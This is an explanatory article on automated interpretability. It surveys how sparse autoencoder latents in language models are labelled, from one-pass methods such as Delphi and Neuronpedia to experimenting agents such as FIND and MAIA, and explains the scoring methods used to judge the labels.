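# Experimenting agents for describing sparse autoencoder latents in language models

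## Sparse autoencoder latents and the task of labelling them

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to describe the parts of another in words. Here, those parts are the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few components from a very large set. Training this network produces thousands or millions of unlabelled latents, which need descriptions, or labels, before a person can use them to read or alter the model. Usually, a language model writes each label after looking once at the texts on which the latent responds most strongly. Researchers have also built agents that run their own experiments before settling on a description, first for vision networks and, from late 2025, for language models.

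### Activations and neurons

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer outputs a list of numbers called its activation, as Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain for newcomers in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*. The list has between 2,048 and 5,120 entries in the models that the Qwen Team (2026) studied in *Qwen-Scope*. Most work on labelling uses the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

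Most of a network's individual units, its neurons, are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on two or more unrelated patterns. Trying to understand the network by asking what makes each neuron respond therefore mostly fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the main cause is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons. The directions overlap a little, but few concepts are present at any one token, so the network can tolerate the interference.

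Superposition may not be the only reason that individual neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common patterns, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only one pattern, the network predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on two of the patterns, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on two patterns, although it is harder to interpret.

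### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder leaves the language model as it is and looks for the directions afterwards. It has two layers. In simplified notation, the version that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) give in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for Google's open autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models, is:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

Here x is the language model's activation at one token, a vector of n numbers. The encoder matrix E and the offset b turn x into M numbers, with M much larger than n. The function σ sets most of these to zero and leaves none negative, giving f(x). The decoder matrix D and the offset c then turn f(x) into the reconstruction x̂, a vector of length n.

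A latent is one of the M units in the middle. Its activation, fᵢ(x), is a single number that changes from token to token. Its decoder direction, dᵢ, is the i-th column of D, a vector of length n that stays the same once training is over. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of those directions:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Many papers call the latents "features". McDougall and colleagues avoid the word because it also refers to the concepts that the language model is supposed to represent, which an autoencoder may not have found.

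Training adjusts E, b, D and c to minimise, on average over a great many tokens, the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, and the constant λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses this form. However, halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ halves the penalty without changing x̂ or making the activations any sparser. To prevent this, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. McDougall and colleagues instead fix every direction at length one. They also penalize the number of active latents rather than their total activation, and use JumpReLU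 as σ, which zeroes any value below a threshold learned separately for each latent. A third design, TopK, keeps only the K largest values.

Latent activations are very sparse. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, out of as many as 34 million, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The latents don't capture the rest, so even a perfect set of labels would leave some of the model's activity undescribed.

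### Steering, and the two sides of a latent

Reading fᵢ(x) shows when a latent is active. To see what it does, one changes it while the model runs. The simplest form of steering replaces the activation x by

x′ = x + α dᵢ

and lets the model carry on from there. A positive α amplifies the latent and a negative α suppresses it. The Qwen Team give a practical case: a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt with stray Chinese text, the team found a strongly active Chinese-language latent, and suppressing it removed the Chinese.

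Other steering methods have nearly the same effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, raise the latent's activation by s times the largest activation in the prompt and then decode, which shifts the reconstruction by that amount along dᵢ. Testing only one steering strength can be misleading, because the effect can change with strength. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered two Qwen3 models with a latent linked to refusal. Refusals of unsafe requests rose until α reached about 0.3 to 0.5 and fell to almost nothing at larger values, where the intervention disrupted the model.

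The text that activates a latent can be quite different from the text it promotes. For example, a hypothetical latent might fire on "cat", "kitten" and "tabby", while its direction makes affectionate words more likely. Its input side is what activates it, which one learns by running text through the model and reading the activations. In "The vet weighed the kitten", the activation is high on the last word. Its output side is what it promotes, which one can see by steering the latent upwards while the model continues a prompt. The model might then continue "My landlord is" with "an absolute darling", even though the prompt doesn't mention cats. The label "cats" would describe only the input side, while "affectionate language" would wrongly suggest that the latent activates on love letters.

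The inputs that activate a real latent can also differ from the outputs it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither suggests alone. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. It activates wherever such words are likely to come next, and those contexts have little else in common.

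Arad and colleagues tried to measure how common the split is. They took 100 random latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, projected each latent's decoder direction directly onto the vocabulary, and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of a latent's top-activating tokens that appear on this list, and the output score measures how much steering promotes the listed tokens. Latents rarely scored high on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third.

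One latent in an early layer activated on the word "primary". Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. Steering at moderate strength with a latent from a later layer, which had an input score of zero, made the model mention hair quite naturally in a story. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures. This result is harder to interpret because these latents may perform intermediate computation, or the 20-token list may describe them poorly.

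### What a label has to do

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the task as finding, for every latent, a natural-language explanation that accurately describes the patterns of meaning or structure that activate it. This definition covers only the latent's inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also want the explanation to describe how the latent affects the model's output, and they require the method to be automatic and efficient enough to run on millions of latents.

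Templeton and colleagues check a label for specificity, meaning that the concept it names is present whenever the latent is active. A second test is the converse, whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. A label can pass one test and fail the other. For the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, the highest activations are nearly all on mentions of the bridge, but weaker ones extend to similar bridges and other monuments, so the label fits the strongest activations but is too narrow for the weaker ones.

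Some latents resist any short label, for at least three reasons.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to remove polysemanticity, but Han and colleagues observe that many latents still respond to unrelated patterns. A latent might fire on words about cats and also on the names of months. A one-phrase label for such a latent must either omit a pattern or be vague enough to cover both.

**Feature splitting** is the division of one broad latent into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows, as when "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Each narrow latent may be coherent, but its label has to distinguish it from the others. Bricken and colleagues found this with base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, and the dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third had no obvious pattern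 until the researchers decoded its top examples and found that they contained ordinary text in encoded form. The label "base64" would have fit all three latents without explaining how they differed.

**Feature absorption** occurs when a latent that seems to track a general feature fails to activate on some tokens with that feature, because a more specific latent activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in Gemma 2 2B that activates on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. The sparsity penalty encourages this by favouring lower total activation. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions of length one, and the token "short" contains both. Two latents, one for each direction, represent the token with a total activation of 2. Because "short" always starts with S, a single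 latent pointing along the sum of the two directions can reconstruct the token just as exactly with an activation of √2, about 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy autoencoder with four known concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only in the presence of another. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption makes labelling difficult because a labeller who sees only texts on which a latent fires cannot discover where it unexpectedly fails to fire.

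### How many latents there are

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents and their labels, hosts a common open dictionary called *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, which has 16,384 latents for one layer of a small Google model. The largest dictionaries come from companies studying their own proprietary models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet has about twice as many.

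| Source | Language model | Latents in one dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | 16K or 65K |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32K to 128K |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, every layer | 16K or 256K |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, four residual-stream layers per model | up to 1 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1,048,576, 4,194,304 or 33,554,432 |

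These figures are for single dictionaries, and the open suites provide at least one per layer, except that He and colleagues cover only the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B. The widest set in *Qwen-Scope* has 131,072 latents at each of 48 layers, or about 6.3 million for one model. In the 34-million-latent dictionary, 65% of latents never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens, but the remaining 12 million or so are still too many to label by hand. Some of the "dead" latents may activate on other text, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found inputs that activate latents in Gemma 2 for which none had been known.

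### One look or a series of experiments

The standard automatic method is one-pass labelling. Software runs a large body of text through the model, collects passages on which the latent is active, usually its top examples, and prompts a language model once to describe what they have in common. The software chooses all the passages before the labeller produces a hypothesis about the latent. If the top examples for the invented cat latent all happen to be about kittens at the vet, the labeller cannot test whether the latent responds to kittens or to vets.

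An experimenting agent is a language model that chooses each test of a latent based on the results of earlier ones and revises the label as it goes. For a latent that activates on text about cats, the agent might start with the guess "pets at the vet" and write a probe prompt, a text that tests the guess, such as "The vet weighed the puppy." The latent stays inactive, so the agent drops that guess and tries "The kitten slept", which activates the latent strongly. It then tests near-miss negatives, which are texts close to the new label that should leave the latent inactive, perhaps a sentence about lions. If the agent can also steer the model by changing the latent's activation, it may discover that the latent promotes affectionate words, which reading activations would not show directly.

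An experimenting agent uses the results of its tests to revise the label or choose the next test. A pipeline that writes test sentences only to grade a finished label therefore does not qualify, even though it runs experiments. Neither does a pipeline that drafts several labels and keeps the one with the best score. Han and colleagues describe the change as a move from passive, single-pass generation to an active process driven by explanations. Each round takes at least one more run of the model under study and usually another call to the agent, whereas a one-pass label takes a single call.

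## Labels written in one pass from top examples, 2023–2024

One-pass labelling began with neurons, before researchers had trained large sparse autoencoders. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each label by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it.

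### Predicting activations from a label

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, go through the procedure. For each neuron it has four steps:

1. Software runs GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and picks out the 20 on which the neuron activates most strongly.
2. GPT-4 reads examples from this set, laid out as a column of tokens with the activation beside each one, and writes a short label.
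3. Another instance of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the label and a test passage without the activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron activates at each token.
4. Software computes the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless label scores about 0.

A label can predict activations well and still miss what the neuron does for the model. Bills and colleagues therefore had a stricter test, ablation scoring, which overwrites the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

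score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron held at its mean)

Both changes are Jensen–Shannon divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over tokens and texts. The score is 1 if the model predicts exactly as before, and 0 if the simulation does no better than a constant. This test took too much compute to use widely, so the team relied mostly on the correlation, which agreed with it reasonably well. They also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, in case GPT-4 was writing labels that only GPT-4 could understand.

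Most labels scored badly. According to OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of these were not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, even on a test set that mixed top examples with random passages to make sure that the neuron activated somewhere.

Part of the problem was the choice to label neurons. Bills and colleagues also started from a random direction in layer 10, then repeatedly labelled it and adjusted it to better fit the simulated activations. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. The comparison with neurons favours these directions because the procedure optimised them for the score, but the result was consistent with later work on sparse autoencoders.

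The simulation score can also be high for labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, illustrated this in July 2024 with a latent that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its label is "the word 'stop'" and the test set has ten passages of 64 tokens. Five are top examples, each with one "don't stop" or "won't stop", and five are random. If one random passage mentions a bus stop, the simulator makes one false prediction in 640 tokens, and the correlation is still 0.91. Usually the random passages contain no such "stop", and the label gets a perfect score.

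*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the 300 GPT-4 labels with the highest scores, treating each as a claim that the neuron activates on every text that mentions the concept and on no others. Precision, the share of texts fitting the label that activated the neuron, averaged 0.64. Recall, the share of activating texts that fit the label, averaged 0.50. Even the highest-scoring labels from this method were therefore often both too broad and too narrow.

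### Revising a label on measured activations

Bills and colleagues also tried an optional extra step. GPT-4 wrote possible counterexamples to its own label, software measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 revised the label using the results. For the label "the word 'stop'", a good counterexample would be "The bus stop was empty". If the neuron stays inactive on that sentence, this is evidence that the label is too broad, which none of the top examples would have provided.

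Revising labels against counterexamples is the earliest form of the experimenting agent, but it is limited because the researchers fixed the order of the steps in advance. OpenAI lists revision among the changes that raised scores but doesn't say by how much. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* (2023) says only that scores improved "somewhat". This is weak evidence for the method, especially since the simulation score is poor at detecting the fault that counterexamples are supposed to fix. OpenAI nevertheless named the full version as a goal, with models that form hypotheses, test them and try again, as a human interpretability researcher does.

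### How Delphi writes a label

Anthropic's researchers used much the same method on the latents of their early sparse autoencoders. But simulation was too slow for dictionaries of this size because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. EleutherAI's July 2024 pipeline replaced simulation with tests that needed less compute. Paulo and colleagues published the full version that October and released the software as Delphi.

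Delphi first runs the language model over 10 million tokens of web text, in windows of 256 tokens, and stores the activations of every latent. This yields few or no examples for some latents. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% in each layer never activated on this sample, and 30% activated no more than 200 times.

For each remaining latent, the software selects 40 passages of 32 tokens, marks the activating tokens and lists their activation strengths after each passage. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, receives all 40 passages together and writes the label. A latent that responds to something spread over a longer text will probably get a poor label, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge. The prompt requires a concise description and forbids lists of alternatives, which suits a latent with one meaning better than a polysemantic one.

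Paulo and colleagues varied this method on about 500 latents and found that several of the changes made little difference. Asking Llama to reason step by step did not help, and showing it 60 passages worked no better than showing it 40. A smaller Llama model did clearly worse, with a median fuzzing score of 0.70 against 0.76, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human labellers both scored 0.75. People did better than Llama on simulation, at 0.36 against 0.29, although this was on only 100 latents. Since a stronger model and people barely improved on Llama when given the same passages, the results are probably limited by the passages or the scores.

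### Detection and fuzzing, with an example

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that predicts whether a latent activates on a given text. They consider this more important than predicting how strongly it activates, because a latent is inactive on nearly all text.

In detection, a scoring model reads the label and five shuffled passages at a time, and answers 1 for each passage if the latent should be active anywhere in it and 0 if not. In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked, and the scoring model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Both scores are the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5 when the two kinds of passage are equally common.

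Take the invented latent that activates on "cat", "kitten" and "tabby", and test it on eight passages. Four activate it:

- "The vet weighed the kitten"
- "The kitten slept"
- "A tabby sat on the wall"
- "Our cat hates rain"

The other four are random sentences about parking fees, a piano, the senate and boiled rice. With the label "kittens", the scoring model accepts the first two passages and rejects the other six. It is wrong about the tabby and the cat, so the detection score is 6/8, or 0.75. With the label "animals", it gets all eight right, although the label is far too broad. Replacing the piano sentence with "The vet weighed the puppy" would reveal the problem, because "animals" fits that sentence too.

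Fuzzing uses each of the four cat passages twice, once with the activating word marked and once with a different word marked, such as "wall" or "rain". The label "texts about cats" doesn't indicate which word should be marked. If the scoring model accepts all eight versions, it gets four right.

| Label | Detection, random negatives | Detection, with the puppy | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kittens" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
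| "animals" | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| "texts about cats" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "words for cats" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Labels for real latents can also score high on fuzzing and low on detection. Delphi labelled one latent "verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The label matches the right words, such as "is", when they are already marked. But nearly every passage contains a linking verb, so the label doesn't help find the passages where the latent activates.

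The puppy problem is harder to fix, because random text rarely contains a near miss. EleutherAI tried taking negatives from latents with similar decoder directions, but reported the results only in an appendix because the method did not properly handle latents that activate together. They also had a model write ten passages based on each of 300 labels and checked whether the passages activated the latent. For a significant fraction of labels, the passages did not, which random negatives alone would not have revealed. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) later focused mainly on over-broad labels.

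### Surprisal and embedding

The surprisal score uses a language model's own text predictions. If a label is good, reading it first should make an activating passage x less surprising. For each passage, Delphi computes

log p(x | label) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")

and checks whether this gain is larger for activating passages than for others. The final score is the probability that a random activating passage has a larger gain than a random non-activating one, so 0.5 is again chance.

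The embedding score treats the label as a search query. A small model with 400 million parameters turns the label and the passages into vectors, and Delphi ranks the passages by their similarity to the label. The score is the same probability, calculated from similarity instead of the gain. It needs the least compute of the scores, and Paulo and colleagues suggest using it to quickly sort good labels from bad.

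The scores do not agree closely. Across 800 labels, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation, while detection had 0.44, embedding 0.28 and surprisal 0.15. Fuzzing and simulation both test for the right token, while the others test more for the right passage. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fit passages from their latents. Fuzzing matched these ratings best, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59, surprisal at 0.34 and embedding at 0.32. Ranking two labelling methods by surprisal or embedding alone would be a mistake.

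### Scoring a latent by its effects

All four scores rely on the assumption that a latent's inputs can be described. The "reputation" latent in Gemma 2 9B got a detection score of 0.6, barely above guessing. Describing its inputs would mean reproducing much of the model's computation up to that layer, but its effect can be described in one word.

EleutherAI found a similar latent in the model Pythia. From the activating passages alone, Llama identified only function words and punctuation. When it also received a list of the tokens the latent promotes, which began with "her", "she" and "herself", it changed its description to female pronouns.

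Intervention scoring is meant for latents like these. Delphi steers the model while it continues a set of prompts, and lets it continue the same prompts without steering. A scoring model then reads each continuation and estimates how likely the label is as a description of what the text has more of than usual:

S = average log p(label | steered text) − average log p(label | unsteered text)

For the cat latent, if the label "affectionate language" has a probability of 0.02 after the steered text about the landlord and 0.001 after the normal text, that prompt contributes ln 20, or about 3.0. Very strong steering can make the model repeat one word, which is trivial to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only at equal strength, measured by how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

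The labels for this test also come from steering. A small Llama model receives ten prompts, each with the tokens whose probability rose most, and summarises what the latent promotes. This is still one-pass labelling, because the labeller does not choose the prompts.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, latents scored higher than the random directions of an untrained autoencoder, and real labels scored higher than labels shuffled between latents. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, as one would expect if some of them have simple effects but complicated causes. The correlation was weak, and it mostly disappeared in early layers, where steering had little describable effect. The result supports labelling the outputs of some latents separately, but it doesn't show that most latents with bad input labels could be given good output labels.

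### Top examples against the whole range

Delphi can fill its 40 places with top examples, with random activating passages, or with equal numbers from each band of activation strength. Paulo and colleagues compared the three, testing every label on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. The median scores were:

| Passages shown to the labeller | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
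|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each band | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels from top examples scored lower on fuzzing and detection and higher on embedding. The differences are small compared with the variation between latents. The middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83 for top examples and from 0.69 to 0.87 for the banded sample. The test also somewhat favours the wider samples, because it draws its activating passages from the whole range. EleutherAI had seen the same pattern in GPT-2 and gave this sampling as the natural explanation.

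Llama used top examples to label one latent as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. In the wider sample, the latent also activated on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. Including these raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

For another latent, the label written from the top examples scored higher. Those examples were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the label scored 0.89 on both tests. Given the wider sample, Llama missed the pattern and wrote a label about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54.

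Labels from top examples generally worked better for rejecting non-activating passages and worse for recognising weak activations. No fixed sample suits both the buffer latent and the food latent, and a labeller given only one sample cannot determine which kind of latent it is labelling.

### Neuronpedia's labels

Most people who look up a latent see a one-pass label on Neuronpedia. One of the site's label types, *oai_token-act-pair*, uses the method of Bills and colleagues, which Johnny Lin adapted to newer models. The site can hold several labels for the same latent. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini both identified the phrase "not only", but the GPT-3.5 label is about adding information or emphasis, while the GPT-4o mini label is about duality or contrast. Testing the latent on a few prompts that use "not only" without any contrast might show which label fits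 better, but the method doesn't include such a test.

A newer kind of label uses more evidence. For a latent that activates on "fact", Neuronpedia shows that the labeller received the top tokens, the tokens that follow them, the tokens that the latent promotes, and the top texts. The published label continues into the model's notes on these lists, including its uncertainty about a very mixed set of promoted words. Neuronpedia's collection also grew when Paulo and colleagues worked with the site to release Delphi labels for dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

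The scores from 2023 and 2024 come from labelling models that are now outdated, but Delphi and Neuronpedia labels are still the baselines in 2026. For example, *Automating interpretability with agents* builds its agent on Delphi's stored activations and scores, gives it tools equivalent to Neuronpedia's, and uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to write and evaluate the labels.

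## Agents that experiment on vision neurons, 2023–2025

OpenAI's researchers fixed the order of the steps GPT-4 followed when it revised its neuron labels against counterexamples. Later in 2023, a team at MIT and Northeastern University let a language model choose its own tests. They first tried this approach on functions whose behaviour they already knew, so that they could check the model's descriptions, and moved on to neurons in vision networks in 2024.

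### Functions with known answers

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of more than 2,000 small functions. An agent can run each function on any input and read the output, but it can't see the code. Most of the functions do arithmetic or rearrange strings of letters. The rest imitate parts of a language model. Relation functions, for example, map an input to a fact, such as a country to its capital, sometimes with an exception like returning "undefined" for every country in Asia.

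Entity functions are the closest to a latent. Each has a hidden concept and returns a number near 1 for words associated with it and near 0 for other words. An open language model, Vicuna-13B, does the work behind the scenes. It receives the concept and a word and answers 1 or 0, and the output is

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the two answers. The output averaged 0.85 on words that people had chosen as examples of the concept and 0.08 on words chosen for other concepts. Another 60 entity functions respond to either of two concepts, like a polysemantic neuron.

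One published run, with GPT-4 as the agent, concerns a function whose hidden concept is road transport. The agent ran four tests:

1. It tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". Only "car" scored high, at 0.98.
2. It tried four words for emotions, plus "bicycle" and "airplane". "Bicycle" scored 0.41 and the rest almost nothing.
3. Suspecting transport, it tried several vehicles and some unrelated words. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost nothing.
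4. Suspecting ground transport, it tried "motorcycle" (0.95), "scooter" (0.54), "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship" (all near zero).

The agent then described the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles. The aeroplane, boat and helicopter were useful near-miss negatives because they ruled out vehicles in general. But the low score for "train" suggested that "ground" was too broad, and the agent didn't investigate this. It also never tried a word like "highway", so it couldn't learn whether the concept extended beyond vehicles.

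In another run, the agent collected the right data but misread it. The function was a smooth step that falls from 9.7 to 0.7, mostly between inputs of 4 and 8. The agent measured it at every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7, but reported that the fall happened between −6 and 0.

To score a description of an entity function, Schwettmann and colleagues gave a judge model the description and three words, one from the function's concept and two from those of other functions. The judge had to pick the word that fitted the description, so random guessing would score about 0.33. They scored descriptions of relations similarly, with input-output pairs in place of words. They compared three methods: an agent that started with no examples, GPT-4 reading ten ready-made examples (two of them related to the function), and an agent that started with those ten examples and then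 experimented.

| What GPT-4 had to work with | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Ten examples, no experiments | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Ten examples, then experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |

On entities, the agent did far worse than a model that ran no experiments. It tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function for *The New York Times* or for arachnids. Once the agent had the examples, further experiments did not raise its score. This may be partly because the test uses randomly chosen alternatives, so "vehicles" would usually pass as easily as "road transport". Experiments helped more on relations, where ten examples can easily miss an exception.

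The agent did worst when it had to write code that reproduced a function. For numeric functions, the code g had to match the true function f closely enough that

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

and GPT-4 managed this for 33% of them. Its code for string functions was exactly right 23% of the time. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it captured the general behaviour and missed a local detail.

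### MAIA's tools and loop

The same group then built an agent for real vision networks. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, call it MAIA. It runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and it experiments by writing short Python programs that call a set of tools. With these it can:

- retrieve the 15 images that most activate the neuron from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs;
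- generate new images from a written prompt, using the image model Stable Diffusion;
- edit an image by written instruction, using a model called InstructPix2Pix;
- run the neuron on any set of images, which returns the activations and highlights the regions responsible;
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the earlier hypotheses, to describe the highlighted regions.

The last tool is meant to limit confirmation bias. MAIA also keeps a log and can consult only the results it recorded there.

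MAIA often starts with the images that activate the neuron most. It lists several hypotheses, which may be broad or narrow or may combine concepts, as in "dogs OR cars", and writes a program to test them. It then uses the resulting activations to revise the list and writes the next program. MAIA is prompted to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis, and then to write a long description and a short label.

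MAIA's image tools can help separate features that usually appear together. Photographs of bow ties, for example, usually also contain a shirt, a jacket and a face, so the top images for a neuron that responds to bow ties may not show which of these matters. MAIA generated a picture of a pet in a bow tie and another of a child in one. If both activate the neuron, the wearer is irrelevant. The agent can then test the tie itself by generating a picture, having the bow tie replaced with a plain shirt, and comparing the two activations. Editing also lets the agent test combinations that a photo collection would not contain. In one experiment, MAIA put antelope horns on a horse.

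### MAIA against one-pass and human labels

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons with known selectivity from an object detector that takes written instructions. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others respond to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The one-pass baseline was MILAN, an earlier, smaller model trained to caption a neuron's top images. Eight interpretability researchers also labelled a quarter of the neurons, using the same tools as MAIA. The researchers typically ran seven experiments per neuron, and up to 39 on the hardest.

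Crowd workers saw the true concept and two labels, and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. They preferred the experts' labels to MILAN's 83% of the time, so the 53% result probably slightly overstates how well MAIA compares with the experts.

Real neurons have no known correct labels, so the team tested whether each label could predict activations on new images. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven matching prompts and seven unrelated ones, and the team pooled the prompts from all three labelling methods. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven best-fitting prompts from the pool for each label, and DALL-E 3 turned them into images. Pooling helps to expose incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, dog images made from another method's prompts can end up among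 the supposedly neutral images and activate the neuron.

The test covered 100 neurons in each of three networks. The average activations on images that fitted the label were:

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA's lead over MILAN came mostly from the later layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, MAIA scored 7.10 and MILAN scored 5.41, but in the block before it both scored 1.28, while the experts scored 2.59. Low-level visual patterns may be harder to put into words or to request from an image generator.

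MILAN is also a much weaker model than GPT-4V, so these results don't separate the value of experiments from the value of a better labeller. Another of the team's tests separates the two better. They trained a small network to recognise four dog breeds on pictures in which each breed nearly always had the same background, then asked MAIA to find the neurons that responded to a breed whatever the background. A classifier using only the 22 neurons MAIA chose got 83.7% of test images right after the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original network. When GPT-4V chose the neurons from their top images, without experiments, the classifier got 69.0% right. The task suits an experimenter unusually well, because top images from the biased data show the breed and its usual background together.

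MAIA's labels were worse when it had only top images or only generated ones than when it had both, which agrees with the results on relations in *FIND*. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 raised the score for ResNet-152 neurons from 3.56 to 4.64 but made little difference for DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that the tools limit the agent more than its skill in using them does. However, DALL-E 3 also made the test images, which may have favoured labels developed on its pictures.

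### Where MAIA went wrong

MAIA's image tools often failed to follow its instructions. Stable Diffusion had trouble generating images such as a flagpole without a flag. InstructPix2Pix sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, so the researchers instructed MAIA to request replacements instead of removals. When an edit fails, the agent may attribute the resulting activation to a change that was never made.

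MAIA also drew conclusions from too few images. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the top photographs. It then wrote a label specific to that scene, without checking whether something more general explained both the scene and the photographs. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and say that MAIA still needs a person to catch such mistakes.

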